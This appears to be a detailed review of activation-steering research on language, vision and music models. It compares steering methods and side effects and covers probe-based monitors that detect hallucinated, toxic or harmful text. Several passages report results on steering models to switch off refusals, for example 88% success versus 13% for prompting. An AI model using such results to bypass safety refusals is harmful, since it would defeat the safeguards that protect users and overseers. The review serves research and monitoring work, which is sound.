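Linear regression ranks first at the word "assistant" and last, by 19 points, when attention chooses the token. The recursive feature machine ranks first at the opening marker and under the attention rule, but not at the line break. Its lead over difference in means when attention chooses the token is 3.8 points, and most of that comes from experts, where it scores 78.6% and difference in means scores 61.0%. On fears, difference in means does better, with 75.6% to the recursive feature machine's 72.7%.

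Hsu and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the *Science* paper, compared three of the methods on 11 tasks and four models. They read the last token and used one fixed coefficient for each task, then repeated the comparison with a coefficient that varies with context.

| Model | Recursive feature machine, fixed | Logistic, fixed | Difference in means, fixed | Recursive feature machine, varying | Logistic, varying | Difference in means, varying |
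|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1% | 66.3% | 69.0% | 86.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 76.3% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 83.6% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 55.1% | 46.8% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 58.6% |

With a fixed coefficient, the recursive feature machine was never the best method and came last on three of the four models. Each average covers only 550 answers, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the advantage it had on the 512 concepts does not appear here. With a varying coefficient, it came first on three models and tied for first on the other. Its advantage seems to depend on both the task and how the experimenter sets the coefficient.

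Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that difference in means finds nothing when two groups of activations have the same average but different spreads. Their method maps each activation to a longer list of numbers through a random matrix and a nonlinear function, adds a difference-in-means vector to that list, and maps the result back. In a test of switching off refusals, this raised the success rate on Gemma 2 9B by 6 points over a method based on averages alone, with smaller gains on most other models. This suggests that nonlinear structure can help steering, but perhaps only a little.

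### Low scores as lower bounds

The steerability score for fears rose from 10.3% with the original recipe to 91.5% with the revised one. The model's weights were the same both times, so the low score was due to the recipe. A high score shows that a model has directions along which steering works, which a given recipe may fail to find. Steerability scores are therefore lower bounds on what steering could do, though not on how reliably it works, since the benchmark counts the best answer across several coefficients. A developer who tries one vector for switching off refusals and sees it fail hasn't shown that the model can resist steering.

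The same caution applies to claims that some kinds of concept are harder to steer than others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* reports that steering gets worse as the target becomes more specific, but also that its results depend on the block, how the training data is paired and the coefficient. In the 512-concept experiment, moods led fears by 88.7 points with the original recipe but by only 5.4 with the revised one, so most of the apparent difference in difficulty came from the recipe.

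### Choosing the strength

The steering coefficient must be large enough to change the answer but small enough to keep the text coherent. The range that works depends on the model and on how many blocks are steered. Davarmanesh and colleagues used coefficients up to 1 when they steered all but the first block of Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered only some of the blocks, they tested values up to 4, since fewer additions had to produce the same change.

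Some of the sample answers come from close to the upper limit. Qwen2.5 32B, steered with yes-or-no labels towards a fear of numbers, described a film villain in fragments such as "Seeing charts, locks in dark, screams at numerals!" The concept is obvious, but few users would want an answer written this way.

A fixed coefficient also pushes equally hard at every token. Hsu and colleagues' Contextual Linear Activation Steering instead uses a trained sensing vector to compute the coefficient from each activation. The benefit depends on the task. Averaged over four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step arithmetic and from 43% to 65% on translation. It barely changed on positive sentiment, from 86.0% to 87.5%, and fell from 82% to 77% on needlessly ornate vocabulary. A constant push is enough to set a tone, but solving a problem or translating a sentence requires different steering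 at different points in the answer.

Varying the strength helped only slightly by itself. Hsu and colleagues tested DSAS, a method that scales a fixed coefficient according to a probe's output. On Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 75.4%, less than 2 points above a fixed coefficient. DSAS learns when to steer, whereas the sensing vectors learn from examples of the desired answers. With training on such examples, even moving a single arbitrary neuron (one entry of the activation) at each block gave 67.2%, compared with 19.3% at a fixed strength.

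On Qwen2.5 7B, prompting the model with an instruction averages 86.8% over ten of the eleven tasks, about the same as the 86.3% for contextual steering. On the eleventh task, getting the model to stop refusing, prompting scores 13% and contextual steering scores 88%.

Contextual steering can also push sentiment in opposite directions within one answer. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return JSON with three labelled fields containing a negative version of a document, a positive version, and an exact copy. They used the same sentiment vector throughout, so its coefficient had to be negative for the first version, positive for the second, and close to zero for the copy. After training on ten examples, contextual steering did well on both rewritten fields in all four models, and the copies were nearly perfect.

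A fixed coefficient has only one sign, so it had to fail at least one of the rewrites. Many fixed coefficients failed both, which is the more useful finding. Strengths that worked well on sentiment alone broke the JSON, which would stop another program from reading the answer. Tests that only check whether a text sounds positive would miss this.

### Side effects on other abilities

Hsu and colleagues measured how steering a model towards one task affects its performance on others by testing the steered model on all 11 tasks. Steering towards step-by-step arithmetic at a fixed strength lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 46 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Contextual steering reduced the drop to 6 points for both models.

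In steering Llama 3.1 70B towards refusing toxic requests, contextual steering cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 92% to 4%, while steering at a fixed strength cut it by 6 points. Contextual steering also lowered its translation score by 85 points. The paper describes contextual steering as avoiding the severe drops of fine-tuning, but these results from one of its own tables are a clear exception. The training examples for this task presumably all ended in refusals, so nothing in them would have taught the model when to answer normally.

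A broader test of side effects appeared in September 2025 as *SteeringControl*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, with 17 datasets and two models. The revised version, *SteeringSafety* (2025), has 18 datasets and three models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Siu and colleagues steered each model to stop refusing, to invent fewer facts, or to show less social bias, then measured what happened to everything else. None of their five methods is a recursive feature machine. They summarise the results with two formulas:

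$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

$T$ is the set of datasets for the steered behaviour, and $O$ is the set for all other behaviours. The scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering are $y_d$ and $y'_d$. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes in scores for other behaviours, whether good or bad. The first version of the formula, as printed, divides by the number of datasets outside the square root. If 16 scores each moved by 8 points, it would give 2 instead of 8, so entanglement figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

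The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, where scores worsened by as much as 76%. Switching off refusals often harmed judgements about simple moral dilemmas, by up to 26%. Steering against invented facts shifted the models' political answers by anywhere from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, which a developer testing only for invented facts would have missed.

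By contrast, Siu and colleagues found relatively small changes in reasoning and on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), the side effects that earlier work on refusal had usually checked. This is partly because they discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit, which would have removed the settings most likely to damage general ability. Their tests also limited answers to 64 tokens and did not let the models reason first, so we know less about the effect on long solutions.

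The strengths they tested may also explain some of the weak results. They tried whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 for the methods that add a vector, with vectors of length one, and two of these methods steered only one block. Davarmanesh and colleagues used values from 6 to 9.5 at almost every block of Qwen2.5 14B, so a coefficient of 3 at one block of Qwen2.5 7B may be too small. The two most effective methods for switching off refusals didn't have this problem, because they remove the activation's component along the vector instead of adding a chosen amount.

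Conditional steering, which steers only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector, reduced the side effects. In the first version of the benchmark, it usually lowered entanglement considerably with a small loss of effectiveness. It works best when the unwanted changes occur on unrelated prompts, and can do little about damage to the prompts the experimenter means to steer.

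In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each at a range of strengths rather than a single setting. A judge scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. They also measured fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and truthfulness. As they increased the strength, the intended effect and the side effects generally rose together. On the 9B model, a trained method that varies its strength by token raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised scale for side effects.

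Among the recipes Yang and colleagues tried, no activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage. They didn't try a recursive feature machine, and they used block 20 for every single-block method on both models. Block 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one, and some methods might do better at another block.

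Most of the tests were in English. When the steered models received instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept often appeared as clearly as it did in English, but relevance and fluency fell more.

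## Worked cases in code, languages, ratings, images and music

Most steering scores depend on a judge model's assessment of whether a text expresses a concept. Some tasks allow a firmer check, because a program either runs or fails, and a note has a measurable pitch. Beaglehole and colleagues tested their vectors on code, translation and product ratings, and later work extends steering to images and music. Some of these results are averages over a hundred or more outputs. Others are a few examples hand-picked by the experimenters, which show what steering can do but not how often it succeeds.

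### Rewriting programs

In the first version of their paper, Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to translate Python programs into JavaScript. They used 300 samples from a collection of LeetCode coding problems. Each training prompt named the two languages and contained a Python program followed by the first half of a rewritten version. The rewrite was in JavaScript for prompts labelled 1 and in Python for those labelled 0.

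The test prompts requested a different program with the same function and didn't mention JavaScript, so any change of language had to come from the steering. The researchers added the vectors at every block and kept the best of five coefficients for Llama and the best of six for Gemma. GPT-4o rated each translation from 1 to 5. The recursive feature machine did best overall, and principal component analysis produced no valid translations.

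They then hand-tested 15 randomly chosen programs with the top rating of 5. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases, and the last one did so after they removed an extra curly brace. A rating of 5 therefore usually means a working program, although with a sample of 15 the true share could be as low as 68% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The test doesn't show how many working programs GPT-4o rated below 5, or whether its ratings were equally reliable for every method.

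The automatic check on the output language was looser. It counted strings typical of each language, such as "def" for Python and "function" for JavaScript, and passed any program with more JavaScript strings than Python ones. Java also uses several of the JavaScript strings, including "null" and "else if", and the instructions to GPT-4o didn't name the target language. A good Java program could therefore have scored 5, though the hand test suggests this was rare.

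Steering failed in one of the paper's examples. Llama 3.1 8B was given a JavaScript program that finds the longest substring without a repeated character and was steered with the Python vectors, but it produced another JavaScript program.

The experiment compares steering methods with each other but doesn't show that any of them is useful, because a user can simply ask for JavaScript and no condition tests such a prompt. Beaglehole and colleagues later claimed that steering can improve a model's abilities beyond ordinary prompting. UC San Diego's announcement names translation from Python to C++ as a task that steering improved, but it gives no figures to show by how much.

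In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) studied which programming language or library a model picks when the prompt leaves the choice open. They computed difference-in-means vectors for pairs of options and added them to three open-weight code models. The vectors substantially increased the use of the target option, and often had an effect even when the prompt asked for the other one. Difference in means had done worse than the regression methods at turning Python into JavaScript, but choosing a language at the start may be easier to steer than rewriting a whole program in another language.

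### Translating sentences

Beaglehole and colleagues used almost the same method for human languages. The training prompts contained a sentence and half of its translation. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 100 English statements and questions for the test, and the steered model had to give another version of each with the same meaning. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 4, with instructions not to penalise awkward wording.

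| Method | Llama, Mandarin | Llama, German | Llama, Spanish | Gemma, Mandarin | Gemma, German | Gemma, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 3.92 | 3.76 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 3.92 | 3.93 |
| Linear regression | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.81 | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Logistic regression | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| Difference in means | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.86 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.93 |
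| Principal component analysis | 3.91 | 3.79 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.86 | 3.85 |

Every score is close to the maximum, so the test can't rank the methods. Principal component analysis, which failed on every program, has the highest score in three of the six columns.

These scores show that the Chinese outputs mostly kept the original meaning, despite the theoretical worry that a vector for detecting Chinese would change a sentence's meaning as well as its language. But the original sentence stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every step. The vector may only have to make the model write in Chinese, with the model using its ordinary ability to translate the sentence. In that case the experiment doesn't test whether adding a vector can turn the representation of one sentence into that of its translation.

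Language vectors can also change the content of an answer. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked in English what to buy in a grocery store, with the Mandarin vectors applied, it listed foods sold in China, such as steamed buns and fried dough sticks. When asked about flu, it gave advice about the common cold with the Spanish vectors, and suggested antibiotics for "bacterial flu" with the Mandarin vectors, although influenza is caused by a virus. These are selected examples, but rating translations of single sentences wouldn't have revealed such changes.

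### Using one language's vectors in another

A vector learned from English prompts, for a concept unrelated to language, may still work when the conversation is in Chinese. Beaglehole and colleagues call their concept vectors "remarkably transferable" across human languages, and UC San Diego reports that the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as in English. The university's statement alone doesn't show that the English vectors were reused. The researchers could have trained new ones on Chinese and Hindi prompts, which would be a weaker result. The announcement gives no success rates for Chinese or Hindi.

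*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a more specific test on Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts mix two tasks, giving the antonyms of some Spanish words and the English translations of others. The experimenters add a vector for antonyms obtained from English prompts. Steering with this vector produced Spanish antonyms. For "caliente" (hot), that would be "frío", rather than the English antonym "cold" or the translation "hot". The vector therefore seems to represent the relation between the words and not the language they are in.

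English and Spanish are fairly similar, though, and transfer may be harder between languages that the model represents differently. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) tested a steering vector optimised for one language on others, and it worked less well as the distance between the languages' representations grew. This is the distance between the model's activations, so it needn't match how closely linguists consider two languages to be related.

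These results are compatible because the vectors serve different purposes. A vector for antonyms can use something the languages share, while a vector that corrects how a model handles one language may work only for similar languages. Even when a concept transfers to a distant language, the quality of the answers may drop more, as Yang and colleagues found with Chinese and Korean.

### Names, word senses and subjects

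Beaglehole and colleagues tested how specific a vector can be by steering Llama 3.1 8B between Isaac Newton and Cam Newton. They tried coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8 and steered either all the blocks or all but the last five.

When steered with the vectors for Isaac Newton, the model answered a question about Cam Newton's accomplishments by describing an English mathematician who wrote the *Principia*. When asked what Newton was known for, it gave an accurate summary of the quarterback's career under the Cam Newton vectors, including his team's Super Bowl loss to the Denver Broncos.

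The simpler methods often gave a confused mixture. With principal component analysis, the model claimed that Newton won basketball championships with the Los Angeles Lakers. With linear regression, it claimed that he invented the first baseball, and in another answer called him Dwayne "The Rock" Newton. These vectors moved the model towards American sport or celebrity, but not to the right person. In the other direction, linear regression did lead the model to attribute Isaac Newton's *Opticks* to Cam Newton, as intended.

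The comparison rests on three questions, and the answers from the recursive feature machine wrongly give Isaac Newton's birth year as 1646 instead of 1643. Asking a hundred questions about pairs of people who share a surname would show whether the method is reliably more specific or just happened to do well on these three.

Similar examples cover word senses and school subjects. Steering with the vectors for the financial sense of "bank" made a fisherman who went "to the bank by the river" find cash machines and teller counters. Steering with the vectors for classical mechanics made an answer about bird flight cover unstable equilibrium and feedback control instead of wing structure.

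Some of these examples are weak evidence that steering changed the answer, because the unsteered answer was already similar. When steered towards biology, the model explained breathing in terms of the diaphragm and the muscles between the ribs, but its unsteered answer also began with those muscles.

### Star ratings

Beaglehole and colleagues used product ratings to test whether stronger steering produces a proportionally stronger effect. Steering towards a person or subject, by contrast, usually aims for as much of the concept as possible. They learned a sentiment vector from the star ratings of Amazon appliance reviews. o1 listed 100 things that people might review, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote a review of an "average" version of each.

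As the coefficient rose from negative to positive, the average rating went from very low through moderate to very high. The result covers 100 items and two models, so it is much stronger evidence than the Newton examples. The vector also worked on subjects far removed from appliances. In two examples, it made Llama criticise a Harry Potter film and praise a student's poor homework.

The average doesn't show how the individual ratings changed. An average of three stars could come from 100 three-star reviews, or from 50 one-star and 50 five-star reviews. Only the first case would show that the coefficient can set a moderate opinion for each item. The distribution of ratings at each coefficient would distinguish the two cases.

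Beaglehole and colleagues present graded steering as an advantage over methods that need yes-or-no labels. Linear regression shares that advantage, but they report curves only for the recursive feature machine. The experiment shows that both models have a direction for graded sentiment, but it doesn't show that a nonlinear predictor is needed to find it.

### Images

The revised paper extends the method to vision-language models, including the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model. UC San Diego describes only one case involving a picture, in which a steered model claimed that a satellite image of the Earth was part of a NASA conspiracy to hide that the Earth is flat. This shows that steering can override an accurate description of a picture, but not that it changed how the model processed the picture, because a model steered towards conspiracy theories might answer a question about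 NASA similarly without an image.

Vectors for steering vision-language models can come from text alone. Developers often build these models by training a finished language model to handle images as well. The research post *Text Steers Vision* examines whether models built this way, such as PaliGemma and Idefics, keep enough of their original text representations for text-based steering to help with images. It reports that vectors derived purely from text improved the models' visual understanding. If that holds generally, someone could steer a model's answers about pictures without collecting labelled pictures.

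*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) steers a model's visual representations towards particular colours, materials, shapes, activities and names. Instead of showing examples, it measures how often the answer changes to match. It uses the same vectors for questions in English and Chinese, which also tests transfer between languages. The table compares the paper's own method with vectors from an ordinary probe.

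| Question and method | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, probe, 256 examples | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| English, paper's method, 1 example | 75.2% | 76.5% | 82.0% | 57.2% | 27.5% |
| English, paper's method, 16 examples | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 43.8% |
| Chinese, probe, 256 examples | 65.2% | 76.7% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
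| Chinese, paper's method, 1 example | 73.0% | 88.2% | 77.0% | 58.2% | 6.0% |
| Chinese, paper's method, 16 examples | 83.0% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 86.1% | 11.7% |

With 16 examples, the paper's method worked about as well in Chinese as in English for colours and shapes, and better in Chinese for materials and activities. For names, success fell from 43.8% in English to 11.7% in Chinese. Unlike common colour words, a name may have several Chinese spellings, or none that the model handles well, which could explain part of the drop.

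The probe did worse than the paper's method in every column, even though it used 256 examples and the paper's method used one. Success also depended heavily on the kind of concept. In English, the probe's success rate ranged from 57.0% for colours to 5.0% for names, and names were the hardest for the paper's method too. A single picture in which the model names the right colour would therefore be weak evidence that it could also be steered towards a name.

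### Music

The most thorough of these case studies is in music, where software can measure the result without a language model to grade it. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) applied their version of the method, MusicRFM, to MusicGen-large. This 48-block model turns a written description into music by generating audio tokens one after another, much as a language model generates words.

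The music probes were trained on synthetic clips labelled by note, chord, scale and other properties. Their inputs were activations averaged over the whole clip rather than taken from the last token, because properties such as a scale only become clear over time. In a test of recognising scales, averaging raised accuracy from 54.6% to 95.6%.

Adding the vectors equally at all 48 blocks made the audio noticeably worse, so Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to blocks where the probe detected the concept well, and added the vector at a random 30% of the steps. They generated 250 samples for each of the 12 notes at four strengths, using descriptions from an existing collection. Some runs also included a written hint, such as "Note: C#".

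| Measure for notes | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct note by probe, steering only | 23.1% | 46.1% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| Correct note by probe, steering and hint | 65.7% | 82.6% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Correct note by audio analysis, steering only | 18.5% | 34.5% | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| Correct note by audio analysis, steering and hint | 53.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 85.1% |
| Match with the text, steering only | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.303 |

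Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy rises from 0.23 to 0.82 while the match with the text stays within about 0.02 of the unsteered model. The 0.23 is the accuracy at the weakest steering strength, not without steering. A user could already reach 0.436 with the hint alone, so steering roughly doubled that accuracy. CLAP, a model that scores how well audio fits a description, gave a text match of 0.332 without steering and 0.303 at the strongest setting, a drop of 0.029, which is slightly more than the reported 0.02.

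The probe that checks the notes is also a recursive feature machine trained on the same synthetic clips, so it might respond to the steering more than a listener would. As an independent check, Zhao and colleagues measured which pitch had the most energy in the audio. The results supported the effect but showed it to be smaller than the probe had indicated. Steering alone produced the right note in 66.5% of the samples, compared with 36.0% for the hint alone.

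Notes were by far the easiest property to steer. At the strongest setting, steering reached 34.4% for four types of chord, compared with 25.0% for guessing and 26.7% for the hint. For scales it reached only 17.6%, compared with 14.3% for guessing and 19.0% for the hint, even though the probes had recognised scales in the synthetic clips almost perfectly. Either the scale directions are good for detection but not for steering, or the probe classifies scales poorly in MusicGen's more complicated music. Zhao and colleagues blame averaging over time, which discards the order of the notes.

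For tempo, they counted the notes or beats that began per second. Steering at −0.60 gave an average of 18.7 and steering at 0.60 gave 31.7, while written requests for slow and fast music gave 25.0 and 30.6. Steering slowed the music much more than a written request did, but sped it up only slightly more.

Wu and colleagues found that prompting outperformed every steering method they tested on language models. Steering probably has more room to help with MusicGen because the model follows technical musical hints poorly. Combining prompting and steering still gave the best results for notes.

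Twelve listeners also rated clips for sound quality and for how well they followed the intended control. Unsteered clips averaged between 54.8 and 59.7 across notes, chords, intervals and tempo, and MusicRFM clips averaged between 70.3 and 73.5. The listeners didn't hear clips made with a written hint alone, so their ratings don't show whether MusicRFM improves on prompting.

Steering weakened the match with the text more when the vectors were learned from real recordings. In a test of musical keys, accuracy rose from 14.8% at the weakest strength to 61.9% at the strongest, but the match with the text fell from 0.315 to 0.247. The loss for notes was small because the training data were clean and synthetic and the property was simple, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of steering music.

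### Combining concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B towards several concepts at once by adding their vectors at each block. They learned a vector for poetry from 100 pairs of plain and poetic sentences, and one for Shakespearean English from pairs of old and modern sentences. Each vector worked on its own, in one case producing a rhyming shopping list. They then combined these vectors with others for dishonest or harmful content.

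The answers show the intended concepts together, which earlier researchers had tried and failed to achieve by adding vectors at the same layer. But the answers were selected, and the first version of the paper doesn't report how often both concepts appeared or whether combining the vectors damaged the text more than using either one alone.

Zhao and colleagues measured this in music by generating 1,200 samples while steering towards two properties at once, such as a note and a type of chord. When the note's coefficient was 0.6, the probe found the right note in 92.0% of the samples, more than with the note's vector alone. But the match with the text fell to 0.133, less than half its unsteered value. The higher accuracy may therefore reflect damage to the music, since Zhao and colleagues suggest that steering made it less varied and so made the notes easier for the probe to recognise.

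Changing the mixture over time did less harm. In one test, Zhao and colleagues faded out one note's vector while fading in another's over 1,500 steps. Across 500 pairs of notes, the probe's average score for the first note fell as its average score for the second rose. They describe the match with the text as stable, but its score of 0.250 was well below the 0.332 measured without steering.

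## Detection benchmarks: the same vectors used for monitoring

An experimenter can also use concept vectors to monitor a model. The experimenter measures how far an activation already lies along a vector, rather than adding the vector to it, and uses the result to estimate whether a text contains, say, a threat or an invented fact. Beaglehole and colleagues gave monitoring as much attention as steering in the first version of their paper, and all their scores below come from that version. These scores are evidence only about detection, because a vector can detect a concept well and still steer badly, as the example of English and Chinese sentences showed.

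### Combining the blocks

Steering adds one vector at each block, but a detector can use several. For each text, the experimenter records the last token's activation $a_\ell$ at every block, projects it onto that block's $m$ concept vectors, and joins all the projections into one list:

$$b = \big[\,a_1\cdot c_{1,1},\ \dots,\ a_1\cdot c_{1,m},\ \ \dots,\ \ a_L\cdot c_{L,1},\ \dots,\ a_L\cdot c_{L,m}\,\big]$$

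A final predictor (a linear regression, a logistic regression or a second recursive feature machine) then learns to predict the label from $b$. With 32 blocks and two vectors per block, its input is only 64 numbers, instead of thousands for each block.

Suppose one block's vector responds to weapons and another's to instructions. News reports mention weapons and recipes give instructions, so neither vector alone identifies a guide to making a bomb. The final predictor can learn to flag a text only when both projections are high.

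Beaglehole and colleagues fit the final predictor on texts they had not used to train the block probes. A probe can fit its own training texts almost perfectly, so a final predictor fitted on the same texts would give the probe's output too much weight. The number of vectors per block ranged from one for toxic messages to six for a task with six categories. When they combined the recursive feature machines with a linear or logistic regression, they used only the top vector from each block.

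### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector classifies correctly. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are toxic, and a detector flags eight messages, six of them toxic. It has missed four toxic messages and wrongly flagged two others, so its accuracy is 94%. A detector that never flagged anything would still be 90% accurate.

The F1 score ignores the harmless messages that the detector correctly left alone. It combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are toxic (6/8 = 0.75), with recall, the share of toxic messages that the detector flagged (6/10 = 0.60):

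$$F_1 = 2\times\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = 2\times\frac{0.75\times 0.60}{0.75+0.60} \approx 0.67$$

Few of the user messages in the ToxicChat dataset are toxic, so a detector can have high accuracy but a low F1 score. With Llama 3.1 8B, Zou and colleagues' method, based on principal component analysis, had an accuracy of 92.6% on ToxicChat but an F1 of only 0.160.

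Conversely, F1 can make a useless detector look good when the concept is common. If half the texts are harmful, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, the same as that of the useful detector above.

### Hallucinated text

Four of the seven tests concern hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact. HaluEval contains questions with answers that may be wrong, and its "general" part contains responses to a wider range of requests. In FAVA, the detector has to decide whether a passage contains at least one hallucination. HaluEval-Wild contains queries likely to make a model hallucinate, which the detector has to sort into six types. These are the accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B:

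| Block probes | Final predictor | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | Recursive feature machine | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 63.7% |
| Linear regression | Linear regression | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
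| Recursive feature machine | None, best block | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Linear regression | None, best block | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Logistic regression | None, best block | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | | 60.0% | 76.8% | 54.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | | 65.2% | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

On HaluEval, every probe scores far higher than both judges, but the probes hardly differ from one another. Combined recursive feature machines lead combined logistic regressions by 0.3 points, while on Gemma 2 9B logistic regression scores higher, with 92.4% against 91.9% for the recursive feature machine.

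The general part of HaluEval separates the methods better because the concept vectors had to transfer. Beaglehole and colleagues learned them from the question-answering data and fitted only the final predictor to general responses. The best single logistic probe fell from 92.8% to 71.0%, and its F1 from 0.927 to 0.244. The best single recursive feature machine fell to 82.0%, with an F1 of 0.669. This is the clearest sign in the hallucination tests that the nonlinear method's vectors generalize better. Combining blocks raised the logistic probes to 81.8%, which made up most of the difference.

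On FAVA, GPT-4o has a slightly higher F1 than the combined recursive feature machines (0.660 against 0.652) but lower accuracy. Each test had only 100 passages, and the F1 scores varied by about 0.04 or 0.05 between random splits, so the two are effectively tied.

HaluEval-Wild has only 50 test queries in each split, so each query counts for two points. The best single recursive feature machine beats the best single logistic probe by 2.3 points, or about one query. Averaging over 20 splits reduces the noise, but all the splits reuse the same small pool of queries.

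Combining blocks lowered accuracy on this task, perhaps because there was too little data. With six vectors per block, the final recursive feature machine took almost 200 inputs and had 250 queries to learn from.

The GPT-4o row probably contains an error. Its accuracy (65.2%), F1 (0.661) and margins of error are the same for both parts of HaluEval, although the parts contain different texts, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other. The figures fit the question-answering part better. Scores for other methods imply that at most about a third of the general responses counted as hallucinated. To get these figures on that part, GPT-4o would have had to flag nearly all of those and about half of the rest. Until someone reruns the test, the comparison with GPT-4o on general responses is best ignored.

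At least one other entry for a judge is wrong. For Gemma 2 9B on TruthGen, a set of true and false statements, the paper gives an accuracy of 51.9% and an F1 of 0.887. At that accuracy, the F1 can't be higher than 0.683.

### Harmful, toxic and untruthful text

The other three tests cover harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages (ToxicChat) and false statements (TruthGen). The table gives F1 scores with Llama 3.3 70B.

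| Block probes | Final predictor | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | Recursive feature machine | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Linear regression | Linear regression | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.907 |
| Recursive feature machine | None, best block | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
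| Linear regression | None, best block | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| Logistic regression | None, best block | 0.731 | 0.683 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o as judge | | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | | | 0.772 | |

The gap between a probe and GPT-4o is largest on AgentHarm, where the probe, a recursive feature machine, scored 0.850 and GPT-4o scored 0.127. The published scores are consistent with a test of 352 requests, half of them harmful. On such a test, GPT-4o would have flagged 12 of the 176 harmful requests and one harmless one, while the probe would have flagged 147 harmful requests and 23 harmless ones.

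The probe is clearly better, but GPT-4o's score of 0.127 also suggests a problem with the question. GPT-4o was asked to answer yes or no to whether a query would be "harmful for an LLM agent to execute", and it almost always answered no. Flagging every request would have scored 0.67. GPT-4o may have applied a much higher threshold for harm than the labellers did, or it may have misinterpreted the question. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 would have let the experimenters choose the threshold on separate data, as training does for a probe.

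The recursive feature machine outperforms the other probes on AgentHarm by a large margin only when the detector uses a single block. With one block, it scores 0.850 and linear regression scores 0.669, but combining blocks raises linear regression to 0.825. The remaining difference in accuracy is eight requests out of 352.

On ToxicChat, a purely linear combination scores highest among the methods that use activations, though its lead of 0.003 is well within the noise. On TruthGen, no probe beats Llama's own answers by more than 0.017. In the *AxBench* detection test, difference in means did as well as a logistic probe, which also gives little reason to expect a more complicated method to do much better.

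Hsu and colleagues later used vectors from recursive feature machines as monitors on four models, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the concept. Accuracy averaged over all blocks was at least 99.8% on every model for step-by-step arithmetic, but ranged from 80% to 86% for toxic messages and from 79% to 92% for a test built on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. A step-by-step calculation looks different from a direct answer, whereas a toxic message can use the same words as a harmless one.

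### What the comparison with GPT-4o measures

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that probes always do better than asking the model itself, and mostly do better than GPT-4o. They take this as further evidence that models "know more than they tell". A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the probes learned from labelled examples of each test, about 4,000 for HaluEval, while the models asked directly were given none.

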